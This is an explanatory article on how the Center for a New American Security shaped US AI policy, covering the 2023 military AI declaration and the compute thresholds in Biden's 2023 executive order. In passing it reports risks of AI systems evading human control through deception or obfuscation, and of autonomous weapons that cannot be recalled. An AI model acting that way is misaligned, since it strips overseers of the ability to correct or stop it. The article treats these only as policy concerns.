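# The influence of the Center for a New American Security on US AI policy under Biden and Trump

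## CNAS and how a think tank's influence can be traced

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank, a research organisation that writes analysis and advice for people in government. It works on national security and defence policy. CNAS researchers have published proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) under Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and some of both administrations' later actions resemble those proposals. Showing that the proposals influenced the government, meaning that it would have acted differently without them, is much harder than finding such resemblances.

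### A think tank without official opinions

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who had both worked in the Defense Department under President Bill Clinton, founded CNAS in 2007. They wanted, in CNAS's words, to "reclaim the pragmatic center" in the national security debate. CNAS still presents itself as independent and bipartisan, and says leaders of both parties have acted on its work.

The conservative Capital Research Center does not accept the bipartisan label. Its online InfluenceWatch profile, *Center for a New American Security*, describes the leadership as former Democratic officials and politicians. That is too sweeping, since the chief executive, Richard Fontaine, used to advise the Republican senator John McCain, but both founders did go on to senior jobs under Democratic presidents. The profile puts CNAS's 2024 revenue at about $14.1 million. According to the profile, the Defense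 Department announced in 2026 that it would limit its ties with several Washington think tanks, including CNAS.

CNAS is a tax-exempt charity and says it does not lobby. US tax law defines lobbying by charities as attempting to influence legislation. That definition doesn't cover advising the White House or the Commerce Department on a regulation, so CNAS researchers can give such advice freely without contradicting that statement.

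CNAS also takes no institutional positions, so its publications carry only their authors' views, and its experts can differ in public. After Trump signed his first executive order on AI in February 2019, CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019) gave each expert's reaction under that expert's name. Gregory Allen called the order an important act that made AI a national priority. Kara Frederick found it "slim on the details" but thought that was fine for a document meant as a signal. Paul Scharre, now CNAS's executive vice president, welcomed it but warned against paying for AI research by taking money from other science budgets.

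The rule is harder to apply when people write together. In March 2025 eight CNAS researchers answered the Trump administration's call for advice on its planned AI strategy. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) lists them alphabetically above a single set of 17 recommendations, so each recommendation can be attributed only to the group. Affiliation with CNAS can also be loose. On the page of its *AI Policy Lab*, the think tank's hub for AI work, 13 of the 26 names belong to adjuncts, who typically have a main job elsewhere. An adjunct's ideas may owe as much to that other employer as to CNAS.

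Several CNAS research programs share the AI work: Technology and National Security; Defense; Indo-Pacific Security; and Energy, Economics and Security. In August 2022 CNAS (2022) announced a multi-year project across these programs on AI "safety and stability", with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its three main strands were finding ways to prevent catastrophic AI failures, studying how the Defense Department could make sure its AI was safe, and working on "compute governance". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. It depends on specialised chips that few companies can make, so a government can count and restrict it far more easily than it can restrict ideas. One tool is a compute threshold, the number of computing operations above which a rule applies to a model or data centre. The plan also allowed for work on confidence-building measures, steps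 such as notification or information-sharing that states take to lower the risk of unintended war.

The project has since replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* now describes five strands, including new ones on Chinese decision-making and on the use of economic tools to shape where AI spreads. The dangers it lists have become more specific and include cyber operations, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Writers in the field group these dangers under "catastrophic risk", the risk that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale through misuse, accident or loss of control.

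### How advice reaches the executive branch

A think tank's visible work consists of reports, op-eds and testimony to congressional committees, which agency officials also follow. Transparify's *How Think Tanks Influence Policy* (2014), an overview of the debate, also lists television appearances, coalitions and close relationships with politicians as methods of influence.

Before making policy, a US agency sometimes issues a request for information, which asks the public for written advice. The agency need not follow any of the answers. It usually has firmer duties when it makes binding regulations. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, explains that under the Administrative Procedure Act an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must respond to the significant ones when it issues the final text.

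Written comments are useful evidence because they carry a date and a name. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information that concerned AI. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, 13 of which were civil society organisations. CNAS researchers also cite their own organisation's work. Chilukuri and colleagues, for example, built their 2025 recommendations on earlier CNAS reports. Tran and colleagues could not establish whether any of the citations in these comments changed an official's mind, partly because many of the proceedings had not led to a regulation.

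Private briefings leave much less evidence. CNAS's AI Policy Lab hosts workshops and discussions for industry, researchers and national security officials, and outsiders rarely learn who said what. Ideas also flow in both directions at such events. CNAS's earlier Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project brought together academics, business people and government policymakers through workshops and commissioned papers, and was due to end with recommendations to policymakers. Some of the people who would receive the advice may therefore have helped to shape it.

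Appointments are the most direct channel, because a researcher who joins the government can write the policy. People also move from government to CNAS. In December 2025, CNAS (2025) announced that it had hired Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in a technology office at the State Department. A CNAS paper may therefore repeat ideas that its author first developed in government.

### Why matching text proves little

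People who run think tanks sometimes admit how little of their influence they can prove. The website On Think Tanks quotes several of them from Murray Weidenbaum's book *The Competition of Ideas*. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared a successful policy to a celebrity's baby that several men claim to have fathered, except that a policy has no DNA test. David Frum, a former White House speechwriter and think-tank fellow, said of useful indicators, "None. You can't measure influence." Weidenbaum held that no think tank is as influential as it claims, especially when it writes to its funders. A writer at the Hewlett Foundation, itself a funder, conceded that "there is rarely a straight line from a paper to a policy change".

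Researchers have tried to measure this influence anyway, using quantitative metrics, qualitative assessments and expert rankings. Clark and Roodman (2013), in *Measuring Think Tank Performance*, saw limitations in all three. The largest recent effort, *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang 2026), uses citations to trace the links among some two million US policy documents from 1998 to 2021, including those of 231 think tanks. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on science, they cited think tanks more than any other kind of source. House committees cited left-leaning think tanks more often, and right-leaning ones less often, under Democratic control than under Republican control. If the executive branch behaves in a similar way, a think tank with CNAS's history should have found it harder to get officials' attention after Trump returned.

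Kim and colleagues note that influence also runs through personnel moves, private briefings and elite social networks, none of which a citation count captures. Those channels may well matter most for an organisation like CNAS, whose people move in and out of government.

A more basic difficulty is that people who measure influence rarely ask what would have happened if the think tank had never done its study, according to another article on On Think Tanks. Someone else might have done the same study a little later.

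A think tank's paper can come out before a government rule and match its wording even though the idea came from the government. In an invented example, Commerce Department officials circulate a draft rule in January that would make drone exporters report every foreign sale within 30 days. They took the 30 days from an old rule on helicopter parts, and a trade association had been asking for the same deadline for years. In February one of the officials describes the draft to a think-tank fellow over lunch. In March the fellow publishes a paper urging the government to adopt the same requirement. The department issues the rule in September, and the think tank tells its donors that the department adopted its idea.

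The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has made a similar point about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. As Tran and colleagues summarise him, a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. More evidence is needed, and five questions help to look for it.

1. Did the proposal come first? A paper that appeared after officials had settled on a policy cannot have caused it. Publication dates are only a rough guide, since both officials and researchers pass drafts around for months.
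2. Was it specific enough to recognise? Chilukuri and colleagues advised the government to attract top AI talent from around the world, which a great many people have advised. They also proposed a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the President's Council on Bioethics. If that turned up in an official text, a reader would have some reason to think of them.
3. Did its author have access or hold the pen? A job in the responsible office is strong evidence. A meeting with the people who worked there is weaker, because it shows only that they had the chance to listen.
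4. Did an official credit it? Credit is better evidence than resemblance, but officials have their own reasons for giving it. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court.
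5. Who else proposed the same? If companies, universities and rival think tanks all gave the same advice, nobody can assign the result to CNAS alone. A detailed proposal with only one known source is more telling, though a search can always miss a private memo.

The answers point to one of four findings. Different provisions of a long policy can lead to different findings.

- *Authorship*: a CNAS author wrote the policy while in office.
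- *Acknowledgement*: an official credited CNAS.
- *Shared proposal*: the policy matches advice that others also gave.
- *Not adopted*: the policy omits or contradicts the advice.

Authorship is the best evidence of a person's influence, but it is weaker evidence of the institution's, because the same official might have held the same views without working at CNAS. A think tank may still have influence when other groups make the same proposal. Together they may persuade a government that none of them could have persuaded alone, though usually nobody can tell how much each contributed.

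### The policies and their legal form

Congress did not vote on most of the policies at issue. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, based on powers granted by the Constitution or an existing law. A national security memorandum is a similar instruction, mainly to defence, intelligence and diplomatic agencies, and the president can keep parts of it secret. Biden signed one on AI in October 2024. Export controls, run mainly by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a licence to send certain goods abroad. Congress has exempted them from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, so BIS can put a rule into force before taking public comments.

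Executive orders, memoranda and export rules are easy to undo. A new president can cancel the first two by signing new ones, and BIS under new leadership can rewrite or drop its export rules. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and, as Tran and colleagues record, withdrew a 2021 Biden memorandum that had committed agencies to evidence-based decisions. A think tank can lose a policy success just as quickly, and its researchers then have to make their case again to officials who may distrust anything the last administration liked.

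The main policies, in rough order of date, are these:

- October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025: the Biden administration's export controls on advanced AI chips.
- February 2023: the Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding US statement that other countries could join.
- October 2023: Biden's executive order on AI, with reporting duties for developers of the largest frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.
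- July 2025: Trump's AI Action Plan, a programme for "AI dominance", his administration's stated goal of lasting US superiority in AI.
- 2025 and 2026: the Trump administration's decisions on chip sales to China, together with proposals for location verification, a technical check that an exported AI chip is in the country where it is supposed to be.
- 2026: federal testing of frontier models, which involves the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. The year also brought Trump's Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, "a significant shift" in the federal approach according to Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

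## The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a short list of good practices for armed forces that develop or use AI. The State Department announced the non-binding text on 16 February 2023 at a summit in The Hague and invited other governments to endorse it. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the Declaration, had co-written a CNAS paper two years earlier that discussed, among other ideas, a non-binding code of conduct for military AI.

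### The 2021 paper on unintended war

Horowitz wrote CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) with Paul Scharre, who directed the think tank's technology program. Horowitz was then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct at CNAS. They wanted to prevent inadvertent war, which starts through accident or misunderstanding. They thought fears of an "AI arms race" were overblown because military spending on AI was modest and armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted computers. But they thought even ordinary adoption could go wrong in several ways.

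Machines might speed up combat until people could no longer follow it. Commanders would then have to hand decisions to software or risk losing to an enemy who did, even if both sides preferred to keep humans in charge. A mistake that officers would normally contain could escalate before anyone stepped in, and leaders might find the war hard to stop.

Horowitz and Scharre also worried about the reliability of military AI. Machine learning usually needs large amounts of data, and very little exists on rare events such as nuclear attacks. A system that does well in the laboratory can fail when conditions change. People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Despite these risks, armed forces that fear falling behind may skip tests. If their rivals reason the same way, the result is what Horowitz and Scharre called a "race to the bottom" on safety.

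A system that works as designed can still cause a crisis. A human officer can make sense of an order to defend a border without starting a war, but in 2021 no machine could. An armed drone patrolling disputed waters might lose its radio link and fire on a foreign patrol boat because its program treats any vessel within a mile as a threat. The other government could not tell whether somebody had ordered the attack. If the two governments agreed to a truce that evening, the drone's owner could not call it back. Horowitz and Scharre noted that human forces have caused similar trouble. Because news travelled slowly, troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed the treaty ending the War of 1812.

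As a remedy they looked to confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War, such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and a 1972 agreement on how the two navies should behave at sea. They discussed 13 possible measures and conceded drawbacks or limits to each:

- *Promoting norms.* A government publishes principles for its own use of AI. If it then acts against them, it loses credibility and may weaken the norm for everyone.
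- *Academic dialogues.* Experts from different countries meet without their governments. They cannot commit anyone to anything, which limits the benefit as well as the risk.
- *Military-to-military dialogues.* Officers ask each other directly about their systems. Such talks are hardest to hold when distrust is high, which is when both sides most need them.
- *A code of conduct.* Governments agree on written principles. A vague code could sap momentum for anything more specific, and disputes over details could drive countries into rival forums. A democracy that kept to the code could be exposed if an adversary cheated.
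- *Public emphasis on testing.* Critics might say that it discourages experiments, and a government could praise testing in public while neglecting it in private.
- *Openness about testing procedures.* An adversary could learn from them and field more effective weapons.
- *International testing standards.* These carry the same risk, and nobody could enforce them.
- *Shared civilian research on AI safety.* An adversary might put the results to military use.
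- *An agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems.* It would set rules for drones and uncrewed ships that meet in contested areas. Countries may have strong reasons to break such rules, as they did with submarines in the First World War. The United States and China already have agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, and incidents have continued.
- *Markings that show how autonomous a system is.* Armed forces could use false ones, and other countries could misread honest ones.
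- *Areas closed to autonomous systems.* The most dangerous places are those that several countries claim, and staying out may look like giving up a claim.
- *Human control over nuclear launches.* A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want automatic retaliation. Without it, that country might be more tempted to strike first.
- *No uncrewed nuclear bombers or submarines.* Some countries may want them because they can stay in the air or hidden at sea for long periods and so survive an attack.

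Horowitz and Scharre added that they did not mean to "specifically advocate" any of these options. The paper is closer to a list of possibilities than a set of recommendations, so it is harder to say what adopting it would have involved.

### The paper beside the Declaration

The Declaration has two versions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the 12 points of the February 2023 version. The November 2023 revision, available in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), has ten points, which commentators label A to J.

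| Subject | Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Promote norms; agree a code of conduct | Adopt, publish and carry out principles for military AI | A: adopt and carry out the Declaration's own principles |
| Law | No measure | Take steps such as legal reviews | B: same, and consider using AI to protect civilians |
| Senior review | No measure | Senior officials oversee AI with high-consequence uses | C: nearly the same |
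| Bias | No measure | Take "deliberate steps" against unintended bias | D: take "proactive steps" |
| Care | No measure | Staff take appropriate care and use human judgement | E: appropriate care, with no mention of human judgement |
| Records | No measure | Auditable methods, data and documents | F: also transparent to defence staff |
| Training | Advised for early-warning systems, but not a listed measure | Users understand what a system can and cannot do | G: same, and guard against automation bias |
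| Defined uses | No measure | Explicit, well-defined uses | H: same |
| Testing | Public emphasis, open procedures, international standards | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | I: nearly the same |
| Deactivation | No measure, despite a warning about systems that nobody can recall | Ability to switch off systems that misbehave | J: same, as one example of a safeguard |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over launches; no uncrewed launch platforms | Human control over decisions on nuclear use | Absent |
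| Dialogue | Academic and military talks | Continued discussions, including on exports | Moved to the endorsers' closing commitments |
| Encounters between rivals | Incidents agreement, markings, closed areas | Absent | Absent |
| Civilian research | Shared work on AI safety | Absent | Absent |

The Declaration matches Horowitz and Scharre's ideas most closely in its form. They wrote that a code of conduct should ideally have the support of the major military powers, but that a statement of principles from like-minded countries could still have some value. The Declaration became such a statement.

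The Declaration's contents match the CNAS proposals less closely. The most distinctive proposals concerned encounters between rival forces, and none of those appeared in either version of the Declaration. The Declaration is more specific about senior review and deactivation, for which the CNAS proposals included no measure. The two overlap only partly on testing. The proposals mostly concerned what governments could tell each other about their tests, whereas the Declaration mostly covers what each government should do at home. The November version does commit endorsers to releasing "appropriate information" about how they carry out the principles, but lets them decide what is appropriate.

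### Where the wording came from

Much of the Declaration's text is older than the CNAS paper. In February 2020, during Trump's first term, the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, which an advisory board had drafted the year before. Its systems were to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" included "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The February 2023 Declaration contains those exact words. The CNAS paper does too, because Horowitz and Scharre reprinted the Pentagon's principles in an appendix, so this shared wording is not evidence of CNAS's influence.

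Senior review has a different source, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which it updated in January 2023. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins and again before troops receive it. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives these reviews as an example of what paragraph C means. Shawn Steene helped develop the Declaration as a Pentagon adviser, and Chris Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army.

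They trace paragraph D, on bias, to the Pentagon's principles and note its close resemblance to one of NATO's. The NATO principle uses "proactive steps" instead of the Pentagon's "deliberate steps", and the November revision of the declaration made the same change. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) read the change as a sign that governments should deal with bias before it appears. A simpler explanation is that the negotiators borrowed a phrase NATO members had already accepted.

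CNAS's researchers did not claim credit for the text. The center's commentary *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), published two months after the launch, described the Declaration as building on the Pentagon's documents. Depp, who worked at CNAS, wrote that the first draft "essentially restated" principles from other US policy papers.

But people connected with CNAS had worked on one of those papers, Directive 3000.09. Scharre led the group that drafted it when he was a Pentagon official, and Horowitz "played a major role" in updating it, according to DefenseScoop's *In major reorg, Pentagon forms new Force Development and Emerging Capabilities Office*. Scharre had therefore already put some of the ideas he brought to CNAS into government policy.

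A non-binding text also had support in the government before Horowitz arrived. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, records that the United States recommended a non-binding code of conduct at arms control talks in 2021. In March 2022, it and five allies proposed "principles and good practices" on autonomous weapons. Horowitz joined the Pentagon the following month. US diplomats may have read the CNAS paper before making these proposals, but they had opposed a binding treaty for years and did not need a think tank to suggest a non-binding text.

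The paper's central idea had also appeared outside CNAS. In autumn 2020 Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney had published a journal article on confidence-building measures for military AI.

### Who wrote it

The strongest claim for Horowitz's role is in *Rules of Engagement*, a University of Pennsylvania profile written after he returned to the university. It says that he wrote the Declaration while he was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities.

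The profile gives the wrong title for Horowitz at the time of the February version. He came to the Pentagon in April 2022 to run a new office for policy on emerging capabilities (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2023). Institute for Security and Technology's *Under Control* (2023), the notice for an event held six days after the launch in The Hague, still lists him as director of that office. He became deputy assistant secretary in July 2023, when the Pentagon merged the office with another. He held that post when the November version came out, so the error may come from confusing the two dates.

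Steene and Jenks credit the Declaration and its endorsements more widely, to "a number of individuals", civilian and military, in the Defense and State Departments, and to allies and partners. Steene is well placed to know, because he took part and worked in the same policy organisation as Horowitz. But an official who wants foreign governments to sign a text has good reason to call it a joint effort, and a university also has reason to praise its professor.

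A slide from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy helps to reconcile the two accounts. It lists Horowitz's office as the Defense Department's lead for the Declaration. He was therefore in charge of the Pentagon's share of the work and probably drafted some of the text himself. But calling him the sole author would overstate his role, because the State Department published the Declaration and ran much of the diplomacy, and other governments negotiated the wording of the revision.

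The finding is therefore *authorship*, which Horowitz shared with many other officials. This is stronger evidence of his influence than of CNAS's, since he was only an adjunct there and had worked in the Pentagon's policy office before he wrote the paper. Without CNAS, the government would still have had its AI principles, Directive 3000.09 and a preference for non-binding rules. It might have taken longer to turn them into an international declaration, but nothing in the record shows that the 2021 paper made the difference. The proposals on encounters between rival forces were clearly *not adopted*.

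### The missing nuclear paragraph

The February version called on governments to keep people in control of every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The November version omits this paragraph. Depp explains that many of the governments that later signed were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise them. He observed the negotiations from outside, but his explanation is consistent with the list of endorsers, most of which have no nuclear weapons. Kahn (2024) also records the removal in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*. The only other point removed from the list of measures was the one on continued discussions, which the November text keeps among the endorsers' commitments.

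The February paragraph reflects, at most, a proposal that Horowitz and Scharre shared with others. They had discussed human control over nuclear launches in 2021. In the same month, as Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* documents, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government advisory body, recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Declaration's exact wording comes from a paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to a nuclear non-proliferation conference in August 2022. Biden's review of nuclear policy included a similar promise that October.

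Depp and Kahn both wanted the nuclear powers to take up the matter separately, and Kahn thought it "could be an easy win". The outcome document of a summit in Seoul in September 2024 repeated the wording. Over 60 countries endorsed the document, but China refused, mainly because of that passage, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Two months later Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the Seoul wording, which also covers every action that informs the decision.

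### Endorsements and objections

For more than eight months no other country publicly endorsed the Declaration. The CNAS commentary had warned in April 2023 that it could "die on the vine" without a serious American effort. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states, by Steene and Jenks's count. Kahn gives 31, perhaps because she leaves out the United States. The total was 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), published by the Pentagon's news service. It reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use* (2024), and 58 by 27 November 2024, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the countries that wanted to join had evidently done so by the end of November 2023.

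Campaigners for a treaty objected from the start. They want binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The note in the American Journal of International Law quotes an official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder. Some campaigners suspected that the United States was offering voluntary principles to draw support away from a treaty. This suspicion was reasonable, because Washington opposed a binding agreement.

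Defenders replied that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most military AI. Kahn pointed out that the Declaration covers every military use, including intelligence analysis, logistics and recruitment, and that talks on autonomous weapons had produced no result since 2013. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" (*US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024). Delegates from 60 countries had just met near Washington and set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain would lead the group on testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal the group on training and documentation, and Austria the group on legal review and senior oversight.

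These groups gave the Declaration some practical use, but nobody could make a government follow it. Meanwhile, support for a treaty has grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states accept a draft from the UN-linked talks as a basis for negotiations. Those talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can still block them.

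The absence of China and Russia is a more serious weakness. Depp wrote that talking only to those who already agree "does little to change behavior". China signed a vaguer call to action at the same summit in The Hague but never endorsed the Declaration. The organisers had not invited Russia to the summit. Kahn answers that confidence-building measures work cumulatively and that this one was a first step. Yet the Cold War measures she cites were mostly agreements between adversaries. If an American drone fired on a Chinese boat, endorsements from countries such as Portugal and Malawi would not help Beijing judge whether anyone had ordered the shot. The Declaration could still encourage its endorsers to build systems that fail less often, which would somewhat lower the risk of such an incident.

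### After Biden

The endorsing states had planned to meet again in 2025, but according to Just Security, the process stopped when the US administration changed that year. The Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn the US endorsement, but it has rejected the kind of diplomacy behind it.

On 6 November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The vote was 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). In its explanation it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Just Security points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which mentions responsible AI only in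 a subtitle and allows "any lawful use" of the technology.

A month later, 85 countries attended another summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 signed its non-binding principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries, not including the United States or China. Horowitz had returned to his university by then. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, he and Kahn suggested that the countries behind these summits take over the training and advice that the American-led process had offered.

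Human control over nuclear weapons remains US policy. The Trump administration did oppose a General Assembly resolution demanding it, for which the United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour and 9 against. Britain and France also voted no. All three governments had promised such control in their 2022 paper, so the votes probably reflect objections to the resolution's other terms or to the UN's role. In May 2026, the Arms Control Association records, the administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all presidential decisions on nuclear use. That promise continues Biden's 2022 nuclear policy and does not come from the Declaration, whose final text left out nuclear weapons.

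## Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris announced the first endorsements of the Political Declaration. The order dealt mainly with civilian AI and covered subjects including immigration, copyright, discrimination and the electricity grid. Section 4, on safety and security, required companies that trained the most powerful models to report on them to the government. CNAS researchers had made a similar recommendation in July, but the head of the RAND Corporation, a larger think tank, had already done so in April, and RAND staff reportedly helped to write the order.

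### What CNAS researchers had proposed

The White House's science office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asked the public in May 2023 what the government's AI priorities should be. CNAS researchers Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) replied on 20 July with *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, which concentrated on frontier models. They argued that developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do, and that anyone could copy a model once it had leaked or gone online.

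They gave two examples from chemistry. In 2022 researchers had inverted a program for finding medicines so that it looked for molecules that harm the nervous system. It produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. In April 2023 another team connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to an automated laboratory. In some cases the system would work out how to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

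Fist and colleagues knew of no reliable way to tell before training whether a model would be dangerous. They suggested computing power as a rough substitute. Developers know in advance how much they plan to use, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Much of their advice followed from that choice:

- The government sets a compute threshold for frontier models and keeps it up to date.
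- It tracks the data centres that could train such a model efficiently and makes them meet cybersecurity standards.
- Those data centres check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power.
- Developers test for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside evaluators.
- They reduce risk by letting people use a model through a website or programming interface, without downloading it.
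- Congress creates a regulator, which licenses the release of frontier models and ideally their development too.

A footnote put the threshold for the next generation of models at around 10^27 "bit operations". Only a handful of developers, with budgets of around $100 million, could have reached it. The unit comes from BIS's chip rules, which multiply each operation by the bit length of the numbers involved. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary ones, a little below the figure in Biden's order.

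A better-known paper from the same month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), also had two people with CNAS affiliations among its 24 authors. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting by developers, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. Tim Fist listed CNAS as his affiliation, and Markus Anderljung listed both CNAS and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Scharre appears only in the acknowledgements. Other authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and according to a note on the first page, not every author endorsed every claim.

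An appendix to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues gives 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, but the paper makes no definite recommendation. It lists "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among the abilities that would make a model dangerous. The order refers to "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The similarity suggests that the wording of one text came from the other or that both had a common source. However, Anderljung and colleagues revised their paper on 7 November, eight days after the order, so the revised text cannot show which wording came first.

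The two July papers, both co-written by Fist, differed on how a threshold should change. Both acknowledged that better algorithms would get more ability from the same computation. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that a threshold could fall over time. Fist and colleagues thought the licensing threshold could slowly rise as safety measures improved, which would spare smaller companies.

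In August, Depp and his CNAS colleague Bill Drexel contributed to a third paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of a workshop that OpenAI held with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper proposed that AI companies and governments test models together and share evaluations and incident reports.

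### The reporting rules

The order's reporting duties covered "dual-use foundation models". AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines these as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Scharre called all three "somewhat speculative" in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), a set of staff comments published three days after the order.

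Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters) and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions, the duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
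- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

According to Scharre, officials chose the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover future models but no existing ones. Leaked information indicated that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The computation used to train the largest models was doubling roughly every ten months, and at that pace it would increase fivefold in about two years.

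Fist explained how the cluster threshold fits the one for models. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum during training, partly because they have to wait for data, and he took 30 percent as typical. A cluster at the threshold then works like this:

1. It performs 0.3 × 10^20, or 3 × 10^19, operations per second.
2. To reach 10^26 operations it needs 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^19), or about 3.3 million seconds.
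3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the training run takes about 39 days, which Fist rounded to 40.

Such a cluster would have needed around 50,000 of the best chips of 2023. Fist estimated its capacity at about three times what OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4.

The two thresholds resemble the advice in the CNAS response. Fist and colleagues had suggested one threshold in total operations for models and another in operations per second for cloud computing. They also wanted to identify data centres that could train a frontier model within a certain time, as the 10^20 figure does.

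But RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had asked for similar reports three months earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 19 April, Matheny (2023) warned of new cyber weapons and bioweapons. In his written statement, he urged the government to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. This 1950 law gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order used the law's power to gather information, as LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains.

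At a hearing on 22 June, published as the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny gave three examples of what companies should have to report: clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^26 operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. The order uses the same threshold for training runs, but its cluster threshold is about 50 times higher than his, so the drafters did not simply copy his list. The order measures clusters in operations per second, which is closer to Fist's proposal, although BIS had already defined supercomputers in a similar way in its 2022 export rules.

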